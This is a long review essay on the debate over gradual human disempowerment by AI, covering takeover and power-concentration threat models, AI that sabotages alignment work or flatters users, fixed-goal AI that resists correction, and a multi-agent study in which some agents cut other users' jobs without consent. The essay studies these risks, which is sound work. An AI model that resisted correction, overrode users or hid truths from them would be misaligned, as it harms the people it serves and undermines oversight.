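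One of the paper's authors mostly agreed with the three conditions and expected the one about AI rights to fail first. But he could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of them failed completely. He said he had very little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and he suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their own firms.

Roger replied that shareholders get most of the profits and could probably spend them on art, or on filling the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to. He asked how they would lose that purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built monuments for its machines. He could imagine an answer to each question but couldn't fit the answers into one coherent story. He wanted at least a caricature of such a story, in which every step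 was plausible and AI systems ended up settling the stars in pursuit of values that no human endorsed.

Another participant put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at about 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a direct takeover by scheming AI after people had taken precautions. The 40 percent estimate doesn't help with Roger's question, because it combines worlds run by a few people with worlds run by nobody.

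### Would people give up ownership?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thought the argument was even stronger than Kulveit and colleagues had made it. He divided the problem into two phases: people first have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then have to remain in control of a world where AI is better than they are at essentially everything. He considered gradual disempowerment the default result if people get through the first phase, and doubted that they would survive it for long.

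Mowshowitz was responding partly to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. Cowen thought AI systems in different countries were unlikely to collude against humanity. Mowshowitz answered that the paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion. He thought Cowen was also wrong to assume that people would own and control every AI system. To make this explicit, he proposed adding a seventh claim to the paper's six, that people will increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own because otherwise they will lose to competitors who do.

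He argues that if everyone had a superintelligent AI that obeyed only its user, a person who wanted some goal X would do best to give her AI a preference for X and set it free to gather resources. If she kept control, someone who wanted Y and had set his AI free would get Y instead. This could happen even if AIs didn't have the legal rights that Roger considered unlikely. Mowshowitz expects many people to act as fronts for AI systems that can't legally own property.

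He says that none of this requires misaligned or disobedient AI. That is true when she sets the AI free. But if she later wants something other than X and the AI keeps pursuing X, it is no longer trying to do what she wants, so it is no longer intent-aligned with her. His argument therefore works only if an AI with a fixed goal is more competitive than one that still accepts correction. Wei Dai had raised this possibility in 2019, and Krueger and Greenblatt disagreed about it when they discussed the two teams.

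Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about the paper's remedies than its authors were. He asked what good human oversight would do if the overseers knew they didn't understand the decisions and might lose their jobs for slowing things down. He thought stopping companies and countries from using AI would take even more coordination than stopping them from developing it. He saw some merit in solving alignment first and then asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent disempowerment. But he didn't want this to be the main plan, because by then people might have done something irreversible, such as making powerful AI available to everyone.

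### Shell games

In February 2025, Kulveit published "Shell Games and Flinches", which describes a year and a half of conversations in which he thought intelligent people had kept avoiding the argument. He took the phrase "shell games" from the writer TsviBT, who had complained that in proposals for aligning superintelligence, the hard part is always in some component that nobody is examining. Kulveit saw the same pattern in responses to gradual disempowerment. When people hear that workers will lose economic power, they say that the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say that democratic culture will restrain it, and when they hear that culture may drift, they say that the economy or the government will fix that. He found this habit especially common among specialists in one of these areas.

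A "flinch" was a sudden change of subject. A researcher might follow the argument about jobs and then start discussing whether machines would ever give better massages, instead of considering what the argument meant for the state. Others decided they already knew the story, for example from Christiano's 2019 version. Kulveit also thought AI companies had little to gain from the subject. He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written in detail about the diseases AI might cure, but had said little more about the economy than that society would need a conversation about how to organize it. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. He admitted that he didn't really know why people reacted as they did.

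The charge fits people who answer each part of the argument with a different institution. It fits Greenblatt less well, because he relied on AI representatives throughout, although Kulveit could fairly ask how ordinary people would get them. Roger's difficulty suggests that the paper's defenders can also shift from one institution to another. If shareholders lose their wealth because the state fails them, and the state fails because the media have misled voters, someone still has to explain why the shareholders let the media mislead voters.

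One reader objected that Kulveit was psychoanalyzing people who simply thought he was wrong. This reader had stopped after the summary because he expected faster progress, more concentrated power and greater difficulty in aligning AI with any goal, including an institution's. A second reader said that people have too little time and that most grand theories about AI are bad. This reader predicted that a recommendation from someone prestigious would help the paper more than making its arguments 50 percent better. Kulveit answered that the introduction took ten minutes to read. The second reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, knew its authors, and still hadn't found it easy.

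A researcher who worked on technical alignment partly confirmed Kulveit's suspicion. He didn't know how to refute the argument, but he noticed that he wanted to dismiss the problem because he knew what to do about alignment and not about disempowerment. He planned to stay in his field because he thought the work was going well, but suggested that others consider switching.

Several readers, like Roger, wanted a detailed account of how events might unfold. One of them asked for a scenario in which people had solved alignment and everyone still died or lost control for good. The commenter who replied expected a few people to survive, but as people they would not have wanted to become. In the commenter's scenario, a man competes so hard to command the first superintelligent AI that he comes to care about little except growth. He then repeatedly asks the AI to make him more intelligent, and each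 change takes him further from what he used to value. The AI obeys him throughout. The reader who had asked thought that billionaires were more likely to go on enjoying their wealth and status, and that they would stay in control as long as nobody gave AI systems strong rights.

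## From August 2025: power concentration or the disempowerment of everyone

Readers of the 2025 paper had asked for a story in which people solve alignment and nobody, not even a billionaire, stays in control. In August 2025, after spending a couple of days on the paper, Tom Davidson wrote in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that he hadn't heard a story that met all three of his conditions. It should not depend crucially on misaligned AI, it should end with every human disempowered, and it should be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

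Davidson thought everyone could lose power even if alignment were solved, but he guessed that this was a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gave no absolute probabilities.

Krueger objected that a danger needn't be as likely as the worst known ones to deserve attention. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary of how much the danger matters, but he didn't change his estimate of how likely it is. He already accepted much of the paper's argument about ordinary people. He found the process far more convincing if it disempowered most of humanity while the owners of capital and the people in charge of AI kept their power, without any of them having planned it.

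### Where the income goes

Davidson argued that people will stop earning wages but keep owning capital. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to human owners. If they are paid, copying should push their wages down to the cost of their computing power, as in Hanson's argument about uploads, and leave them nothing to save. If their wages stay above that, governments can tax away more than half and give it to people.

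Duvenaud replied that the argument about copying would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition is supposed to push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage, and he expected some AI systems to do the same. He thought taxing them would be as hard as taxing companies, because a machine can pass off its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson noted that this could shift the economy toward machines even if nobody paid them. But an intent-aligned system has no private consumption to disguise, so the objection applies mainly to misaligned AI.

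Duvenaud also gave an example that involved no misbehaving AI: most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were.

By December 2026, OpenAI was the only one of the three still private. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, went public in June, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Anthropic followed on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI's chief executive had ruled out a share offering in 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the offering had been delayed to the first half of 2027, in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising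 Continues*.

The offerings came too late to give the public much of the early growth. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for ordinary investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. By that count, the whole offering was about 5.4 percent of the company, and ordinary investors' part was at most 1.1 percent. They could buy more on the stock exchange, but only after most of that growth had happened.

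Ngo (2026) mentioned in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* that Wei Dai had once declined to invest in Anthropic for moral reasons, and that by March 2026 he would have made more than 400 times his money. An investor who bought in the November offering had gained about 17% by the end of the first day, while one who bought when trading opened at $111.50 had lost about 13%.

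One reader of Davidson's post asked why any of this should help AI systems gain on people, since the same rules keep AI from investing. Duvenaud answered that the AI systems that do get access, perhaps because they work inside the new companies, can copy themselves and build quickly on their advantage. The reader replied that people with the same access and good AI could also build quickly on theirs. Davidson concluded that the restrictions favor the people who are allowed to invest over everyone else, human or AI. The history of the three companies supports him so far, because the early gains went to other people.

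Duvenaud was more persuasive about security. A worker who loses her savings can earn a living again, but someone who lives entirely on capital may starve if she loses it. Davidson suggested that a government could tax AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. People would not have to ask for a new payment every year, but they would still need the government to protect the account.

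### Culture and its customers

Davidson expected people to keep control of culture as well, because they would be paying for it. AI might make most films and songs, but it would have to make what people wanted. He also thought that people harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want. For example, he thought that anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan for small payments, influenced Musk's political opinions even though Musk was enormously richer than they were. Davidson argued that people would still control this influence because they would own the AI systems that produced culture. But Duvenaud noted that the owners may be shareholders in a company that competes to produce the most addictive posts.

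Duvenaud described a present-day version in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded the same month. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its makers know that it's clickbait, but those who make something better lose their audience. Giving every viewer and maker a faithful AI wouldn't change that. This is a fair example of a market producing something that few of the people involved like, although they can still regulate it.

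### Whose orders would a government's AI follow?

Davidson found it hardest to see how the people at the top, such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies, could lose power. Like Shulman in 2021, he argued that honest AI would warn them and that only a few of them would have to agree. They would also have a reason to keep their agreements, because they would deal with one another repeatedly. At worst, a leader could wait in a bunker while AI systems competed fiercely above ground, then take control of whatever his own systems had won.

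Kulveit first answered that by "aligned" he meant a system that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that isn't terrible. He thought everyone could lose power even if AI met that standard. If "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agreed with Davidson. Davidson replied that even with AI that met only the lower standard, he considered gradual disempowerment a much smaller danger than power-seeking AI. So clearer definitions alone wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

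Kulveit also rejected the idea that a few dozen people control a state or a large company. He repeated his argument against Greenblatt that leaders often serve their institutions. He argued that if the American government's AI serves the government as a whole, officials will end up approving decisions that no human really controls. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to fight that.

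Davidson asked what would make the AI serve the state rather than its leaders, and why the leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

Suppose a law requires the ministry's AI to follow the statutes and forbids any single official to alter it. The minister can't turn it into her personal tool, and the legislature can still change the statutes, so people remain in control as long as legislators understand the system well enough to agree on a change. If they don't, the rule that prevents a dictatorship also stops them from correcting the AI. Kulveit didn't show that this would happen, but his example reveals a conflict between the two goals. Requiring more people to consent before anyone can redirect a government's AI makes it harder for one of them to seize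 it, but also harder for all of them to change what it does.

### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit cited the British monarchy as evidence that formal power can become empty. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from organizations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The office still bears his title, but he no longer has much say over the taxes or how the money is spent.

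A commenter objected that monarchs did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II tried again and was deposed in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. According to the commenter, later British kings gave up their remaining powers partly to keep their castles and their lives. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over a few countries and the others then surrendering, which sounds more like an ordinary AI takeover.

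The later history partly supports Kulveit. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since Anne in 1708, and none has dismissed a government since William IV in 1834. These powers disappeared through disuse, without another civil war, although every monarch knew what had happened to Charles.

The same commenter saw a closer parallel in what the kings read. Most of the best writers were commoners, and they persuaded some aristocrats that the people should have more power. The French court put up with Voltaire because none of its flatterers were as funny. AI might make such talent less scarce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 percent of what AI wrote, that share might be as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose the side they preferred.

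The example has a more basic weakness as a test of the larger argument. Royal power passed to ministers, members of Parliament and eventually voters, who all had ambitions of their own. If every soldier and tax collector had been intent-aligned with Charles, Parliament would have had a much harder time defeating him. The monarchy shows that someone can keep a title while losing its power, but here other people gained that power.

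### Would partly aligned AI stay that way?

Davidson thought gradual disempowerment was most distinctive as a danger if AI stayed somewhat misaligned without seeking power. He doubted that this would last, because people would put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, they would help produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, people would face the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

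He allowed for a third possibility, in which the systems care only about being rewarded and neither help nor sabotage. He expected people to notice this but wasn't certain they could fix it. Alignment might also become harder as AI became more intelligent, so that even a huge research effort kept falling behind.

Krueger, who had told Greenblatt that he expected the costs of safety to persist, objected that people may know how to align AI and still not do it, because competition would stop companies from paying those costs. "Solving alignment" can therefore mean either that researchers have a method or that the systems in use are aligned. Davidson's argument about rapid research mainly supports the first, and supports the second only if the researchers can also make the method cheap. Davidson's millions of AI researchers could work on that too, but neither he nor Krueger had an estimate of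 how far the cost would fall.

Davidson also argued that much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait, because a slow process gives people time to observe it and they will later have better AI to help them respond. Duvenaud gave a reason not to wait when he told 80,000 Hours that people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly. He expected their influence to shrink and their ability to coordinate to improve, but didn't know which would happen first. If their influence shrinks first, people who postponed the work may have too little left to use the results.

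### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then tried to write the story he had found missing. In his first version, AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. About 20 leading AI companies and several groups of countries compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the companies' models for customers. People get ahead of their neighbors by using AI systems, even though the systems devote part of their output to worthless projects of their own. People justify this by coming to believe that AI deserves some freedom, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. They choose AI systems that don't contradict them.

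More cautious investors have to use the same systems or fall behind. In the end, a person gets a tiny benefit from her AI, while more than 99 percent of what it produces goes to its own aims. Hundreds of powerful people could stop this together, but none of them expects to die and many deny that anything is being lost. They also face technical obstacles. One country's AI can't trust the promises of another country's AI without inspecting the other AI's code and training data. The second country won't allow this, because the inspector might pass on its secrets.

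Davidson thought this story was coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. Large cultural changes often happen because older people die, and he expected them to live much longer. Duvenaud replied that older people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and gradually leave the places where decisions are made. He expected the same to happen to almost everybody.

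In the second version, people have solved alignment, but customers dislike AI that tells them hard truths, so companies sell AI that flatters them instead. The companies won't admit this even to themselves, and eventually their own owners and employees have no honest advisers either. Some people still want the truth and use strategy-stealing to protect their share of the world's wealth, but they own less than 1 percent of it and would lose any vote on how humanity will use the stars.

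This convinced Davidson more than he had expected, though he still didn't consider it a large danger. AI has to be honest wherever people can check its answers, and he thought this honesty might well carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want a truthful system for their own use.

The second version isn't quite consistent with its own premise. If a woman would want to know that she is losing control, an AI that hides this from her isn't trying to do what she wants, even if its developer knows how to build one that does. The story satisfies Christiano's definition only if she would rather not know, like the people in Byrnes's examples who avoid unwelcome advice.

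Krueger proposed a case without deception. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then let her AI take over her domain and do as it likes. Every leader who accepts this bargain puts pressure on the rest, because those who refuse may not keep enough power to have a say later. Davidson thought this story involved misalignment, since otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented her. Krueger disagreed, arguing that the world can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals.

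But it's unclear why an intent-aligned AI would want her domain in a hundred years. The bargain makes sense if the most capable AI has aims of its own, or if keeping AI aligned for that long would put her at such a disadvantage that she would lose to her rivals first. Krueger's "true objection" was about this disadvantage, known as the alignment tax. If he is right, a leader could get honest advice, understand it and still choose to give up control. This comes closer to supporting the pessimistic thesis than Davidson's own stories do, but it depends on the alignment tax being large and not going away.

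### Handing decisions to AI

Davidson disagreed with the paper about whether giving decisions to AI is bad. He wrote that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI "could be a grave mistake." He compared human leaders in a world with aligned AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions. But he wanted strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned before handing over control.

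Duvenaud held a similar view about the distant future. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good outcome AI would probably make most decisions, provided that people would approve of how it was running things if asked. He was much less confident about how people would get there. He called aligned AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but doubted that governments would let everyone have one. A government has little reason to allow an AI that can organize an effective protest against it, so it might keep fully obedient systems for itself and leave the public with restricted ones.

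Duvenaud also feared that governments would have new reasons to restrict freedom. If people lived on government payments, campaigning for larger payments would be their main way to get ahead. Most people today have jobs and can't block roads all day, but he thought a state might collapse if 30 or 40 percent of the population had time to. Governments would then crack down, and they would no longer need people to move around freely for work.

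These reasons to worry apply much more to citizens than to the officials who keep the unrestricted AI. Duvenaud acknowledged that he could not conclusively explain how people would eventually lose even a small remaining share of the world's income. He thought the most likely future was a mixture, in which people gradually lose some of their influence and then a coup or misaligned AI quickly takes the rest. That is close to Davidson's view that gradual disempowerment is mainly a useful way to think about the other two dangers.

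### Rich but dependent

In March 2026, Richard Ngo, who had questioned part of Christiano's account in 2019, criticized a way of thinking that many of the optimists share, though his post doesn't mention gradual disempowerment. He argues that people who reason mostly in economic terms tend to overlook autonomy, by which he roughly means the ability to survive and carry out your plans even when others work against you. He calls such reasoning "econ-brained" and names Hanson, Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who apply it to AI.

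Economists usually study small changes in ordinary conditions, but political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. A tyrant who executes only a few people can control a whole country, because everyone else informs on dissidents to prove their loyalty. A shareholder might receive dividends for fifty years and still have no power, if the government could stop them whenever she became inconvenient.

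One of his examples is a tax on the value of land. Economists like it because it doesn't discourage production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community center earns $20,000 a year on a plot worth $1 million. A 30 percent income tax costs it $6,000, and it can pay less by earning less. A 5 percent land tax costs it $50,000 whatever it earns, so it has to sell the plot or become a business. Duvenaud had pointed to the same effect in his interview. Property taxes already push older people out of large houses to make room for families, and he imagined a machine economy pushing out humans in general the same way.

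Ngo grants that economic thinkers correctly predicted how AI would spread through society and how much money would flow into it. He suggests that their methods may work best while institutions are stable, but he mostly leaves readers to apply his criticism to AI. Greenblatt judges who has power by who gets to spend the profits. Ngo's criticism weakens that test, because people can spend the profits only while somebody stronger lets them.

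### Could peaceful disempowerment be good?

On January 30, 2025, the day Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked in a comment whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing. He argued that Europe's aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the Industrial Revolution, but few people regret it, because many aristocrats were no worse off in absolute terms and almost everyone else gained. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, and he saw no good reason to care more about minds made of cells than minds made of silicon. He thought people could live off their property, as retired people do now, and the law would protect them.

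Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, had sounded quite different in 2023, when he described a future in which AI's share of economic output rises from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within one to ten years. People retire, the values of almost perfectly aligned AI systems slowly drift, and the systems eventually stop following human instructions. He called this "very bad" and somewhat likely. His main reason for not putting the probability above 50 percent was that people could use AI to predict the outcome and ask how to avoid it.

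When Kulveit later quoted this to him, Barnett said his views had changed, but less than Kulveit thought. He said he should have distinguished violent disempowerment, which he still considered bad, from a voluntary transfer of power through law and trade, which he thought would probably be good or at least neutral.

Another participant asked about AI systems that legally buy up farmland until people can't feed themselves. Barnett said that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but he expected so much wealth that people could easily live on dividends, welfare, charity, help from relatives, or jobs for which customers preferred a human. Most of these sources of income depend on other people's goodwill or on a state that enforces people's claims. His argument therefore assumes the legal protection that Kulveit and Duvenaud expect to weaken.

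It also concerns a different kind of AI. Barnett hopes for a future in which AI systems have their own goals and legal rights and trade with people as equals. If every system instead tried only to do what its principal wanted, people could lose control without any new group gaining the freedom to pursue its goals. The systems might still have experiences that matter, but a runaway competition between obedient systems would not ensure that those experiences were good.

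Duvenaud expects arguments like Barnett's to become more popular and to speed up the process. He suggests that a family living on an acre of land might one day seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could run millions of digital minds that people considered more deserving. In a December 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he again raised the possibility that aligning AI with humans would become unpopular.

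People often tell Duvenaud that earlier generations would have been wrong to impose their values on us, and that we would be equally wrong to impose ours on the future. He considers this an illusion, because if we measure moral progress by how closely a society agrees with us, the past will always seem to have been improving and any later change in values will look like decline. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this holds only if there is no objective moral truth for societies to discover. Duvenaud answered that even if there were one, AI systems shaped by competition would have no particular reason to care about it.

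Duvenaud's own forecast depends heavily on these values. When Wiblin asked for his probability of doom, he said 70 to 80 percent by 2100, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. He estimated that his answer would be only 5 to 10 percent if he counted a future full of whatever beings competition produced as a good one. Most of that remaining risk was that some permanent world power would impose the wrong values on everyone.

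## 2025 and 2026: research programs, proposals for institutions and first measurements

The arguments of early 2025 rested mostly on history, simple models and imagined scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues began asking for firmer support for these arguments in May, when Raymond Douglas, joint lead author of their paper, posted "Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects". He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours.

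### Research projects and workshops

Several of the projects concern objections to the paper. Douglas wanted someone to develop the best versions of the strategy-stealing argument and of the claim that aligned AI could solve the problem, and to identify the assumptions each depends on. He noted that existing models often assume property rights, but he expected that these rights would not protect human influence by default. He suggested studying earlier shifts of power, such as the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy and the rule of the East India Company.

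Douglas also thought some readers had wrongly reduced the paper to a warning about competition. If aligned AI delegates could bargain for everyone at no cost, he expected many of the dangers, though not all, to shrink a great deal. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, lead people to harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage. Douglas came partway to Greenblatt's position by treating bargaining by aligned AI as a remedy for much of the problem. His view also raises the testable question of whether AI systems serving different people bargain well.

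His most ambitious project was a theory of how citizens shape their state and culture, which in turn shape what citizens want. Douglas hoped for a "friendly Leviathan", a social order neither too strong nor absent. He thought people would probably have to wait for aligned AI of nearly human ability to work out the theory. This part of the authors' program therefore depends on single-single alignment, and on people still having enough influence by then to use the theory.

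One commenter questioned a more practical proposal, to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them. The commenter thought full automation would soon follow anyway, and didn't see what keeping human work useful for slightly longer would achieve. Douglas replied that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is worth prolonging because it may be especially valuable for preparing. The commenter expected any delay to be minor, and still couldn't form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims.

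Duvenaud and others organized a series of workshops on society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organizers asked what roles people could play in that society and which good outcomes, if any, would be stable. The workshop took place on July 14, 2025, with support from a University of Toronto institute, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

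In a talk described in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces governments to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell answered with a model in which two competing states can settle into an equilibrium that maintains their citizens' welfare. His result fits Shulman's point that only a few governments would have to agree, but it doesn't show what happens with many states, or how two states would reach the good equilibrium. Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "Locusts", who want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Bostrom had raised a similar question in 2004.

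Duvenaud left the workshop believing that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI. He thought the best plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold." The optimists had been relying on roughly those two things all along. Duvenaud also worried that the workshop might give outsiders the false impression that experts had the situation under control.

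A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. The draft program in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included Deger Turan on concrete mechanisms for a slow loss of control and Millidge on when competition leads to recognizable values. For the third, in Berkeley in May 2026, the organizers asked more specific questions in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*: how political systems can adapt once they no longer need people, what happens if AI systems become independent economic actors, and where AI systems' values will come from. The announced speakers included both sides of the 2021 dispute, with Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Critch on "Schelling Goodness". Seb Krier's topic, "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", was close to Douglas's idea of AI delegates. "Coasian" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who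 studied how people can settle a harm such as pollution by making a deal.

### Full-stack alignment

The most developed proposal for changing institutions was *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by more than thirty researchers, including Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh. They start from the pessimistic thesis, arguing that an AI system can be perfectly aligned with the organization that runs it and still do harm if the organization's goals conflict with other people's. They want to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

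Edelman and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to information being lost as it passes from one level to the next. For example, a woman joins a social network because she wants close friendships. The platform records this as time spent on the site, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each level can serve the one above it faithfully even though the measures no longer reflect her wish for close friendships. They add that shared goals are hard to express through such measures, and that democratic correction takes years while technology changes faster.

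Edelman and colleagues blame the two usual ways of telling a machine what people want. A list of preferences records that someone chose A over B but not why, so an addiction looks the same as a considered choice. Written principles give reasons but leave too much open. For example, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value and record how values support one another, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says.

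In one existing method, participants say how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and a chatbot interviews each of them about what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Someone who first wanted to quote the Bible at her might, on reflection, care about whether she could talk to a trusted mentor with more experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and an algorithm combines the judgments into a "moral graph" that shows which values the group considers wisest in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent called the process and its result fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

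Their main economic application is a "market intermediary", an AI-assisted buyer that negotiates for many customers at once. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people each pay an intermediary $20 a month for an AI companion. For each customer, the intermediary pays the companion's maker $5 a month, and the other $15 only if the customer's life is going better by her own standards. If a customer wants more confidence with other people, the maker of an ordinary subscription companion would earn $20 a month whether it helped her see her friends or kept her at home talking to it. With the intermediary, the maker would earn only $5 if the companion kept her at home.

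This changes which behavior is rewarded, in addition to passing on better information. The change matters for the pension fund, whose managers may already know that their clients care about more than returns, but lose those clients to rivals when they act on it. An intermediary that controlled the savings of millions of people could reward funds for keeping companies answerable to those people.

The proposal faces serious objections. The maker would now profit by persuading customers that their lives were going well, which is the problem with proxies that Christiano described in 2019. Edelman and colleagues say the measure of flourishing has to resist manipulation, but they list how to build one as an open question. The intermediary also gets its bargaining power from its customers' money. If they had lost their wages and lived on government payments, the state could weaken the intermediary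 by cutting those payments. A ruler who no longer needs his citizens could also ignore their values, even if he understood them perfectly. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. The 89 percent result is encouraging, but it comes from one discussion of a chatbot's advice, and nobody in that study had to give up money or power when their side lost.

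### Separate agents and shared resources

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is sufficient. It predicts that some of them will become "agent-only" where AI agents are faster or cheaper. Krueger had made a similar prediction about company boards. If institutions do become agent-only, much will depend on how well agents that serve different people deal with one another. Christiano, Kosoy and Critch could only guess about this in 2021.

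Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 simulated scenarios where several users need the same limited resource. Either one AI agent serves all of them or each user has their own agent, and the separate agents can usually message one another. The main runs used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, with separate agents that could communicate.

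| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | Opus 64%, Sonnet 32% | Opus 30%, Sonnet 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | Opus 92%, Sonnet 93% | Opus 81%, Sonnet 78% |
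| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | Opus 84%, Sonnet 74% | Opus 71%, Sonnet 65% |
| Group meals and trips | Whether the final order or booking honors one user's request | About twice as often as with separate agents | About half as often |

In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers had 92 jobs that would use 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but a budget of only 100 million. Because of this shortfall, someone had to decide which jobs mattered most, but often nobody did. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for one of the OpenAI models. Larger teams also used more of the budget on work they never finished.

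In the group bookings, agents usually sent the relevant request, but the agent placing the order often didn't wait for it. In the runs that ended in an order, the request reached the ordering agent at least 94 percent of the time, but that agent had the request in view when ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Agents also overrode other users' choices in about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs.

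The scores measure the group's result, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent served its own user badly. For example, a researcher whose unimportant job should have been dropped is better off with an agent that tries to keep it. But idle agents, unfinished jobs and unread messages helped hardly anyone. Most of these failures look like incompetence at working together, which *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* treats separately from misalignment.

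One result suggests that better group outcomes don't always mean more influence for users. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group got more done while some of its members lost influence, which is a very small example of the trade-off that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

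Simple remedies worked surprisingly well. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to fob off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the 84 percent achieved by a single agent serving everyone without those instructions. In the computing scenarios, teams of four and eight also beat the single agent once they had a leader that ranked jobs by value. For the bookings, the researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46 percent when they reran the cases without the check.

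The failures can support Critch's view, because loyal service to each user didn't produce cooperation by itself. But capable agents cooperated much better once someone told them how, which gives Christiano and Kosoy some support too. The researchers chose those remedies after seeing what went wrong, however, and they point out that shared workspaces may have no one who can appoint a leader. Each simulation also covers a single task, and the users never lose the ability to replace their agents, so the simulations can't show whether bad coordination would reduce human influence over many years. Putting one agent in charge of everything wouldn't be an obvious solution for a society either, since whoever controlled that agent would have a great deal of power.

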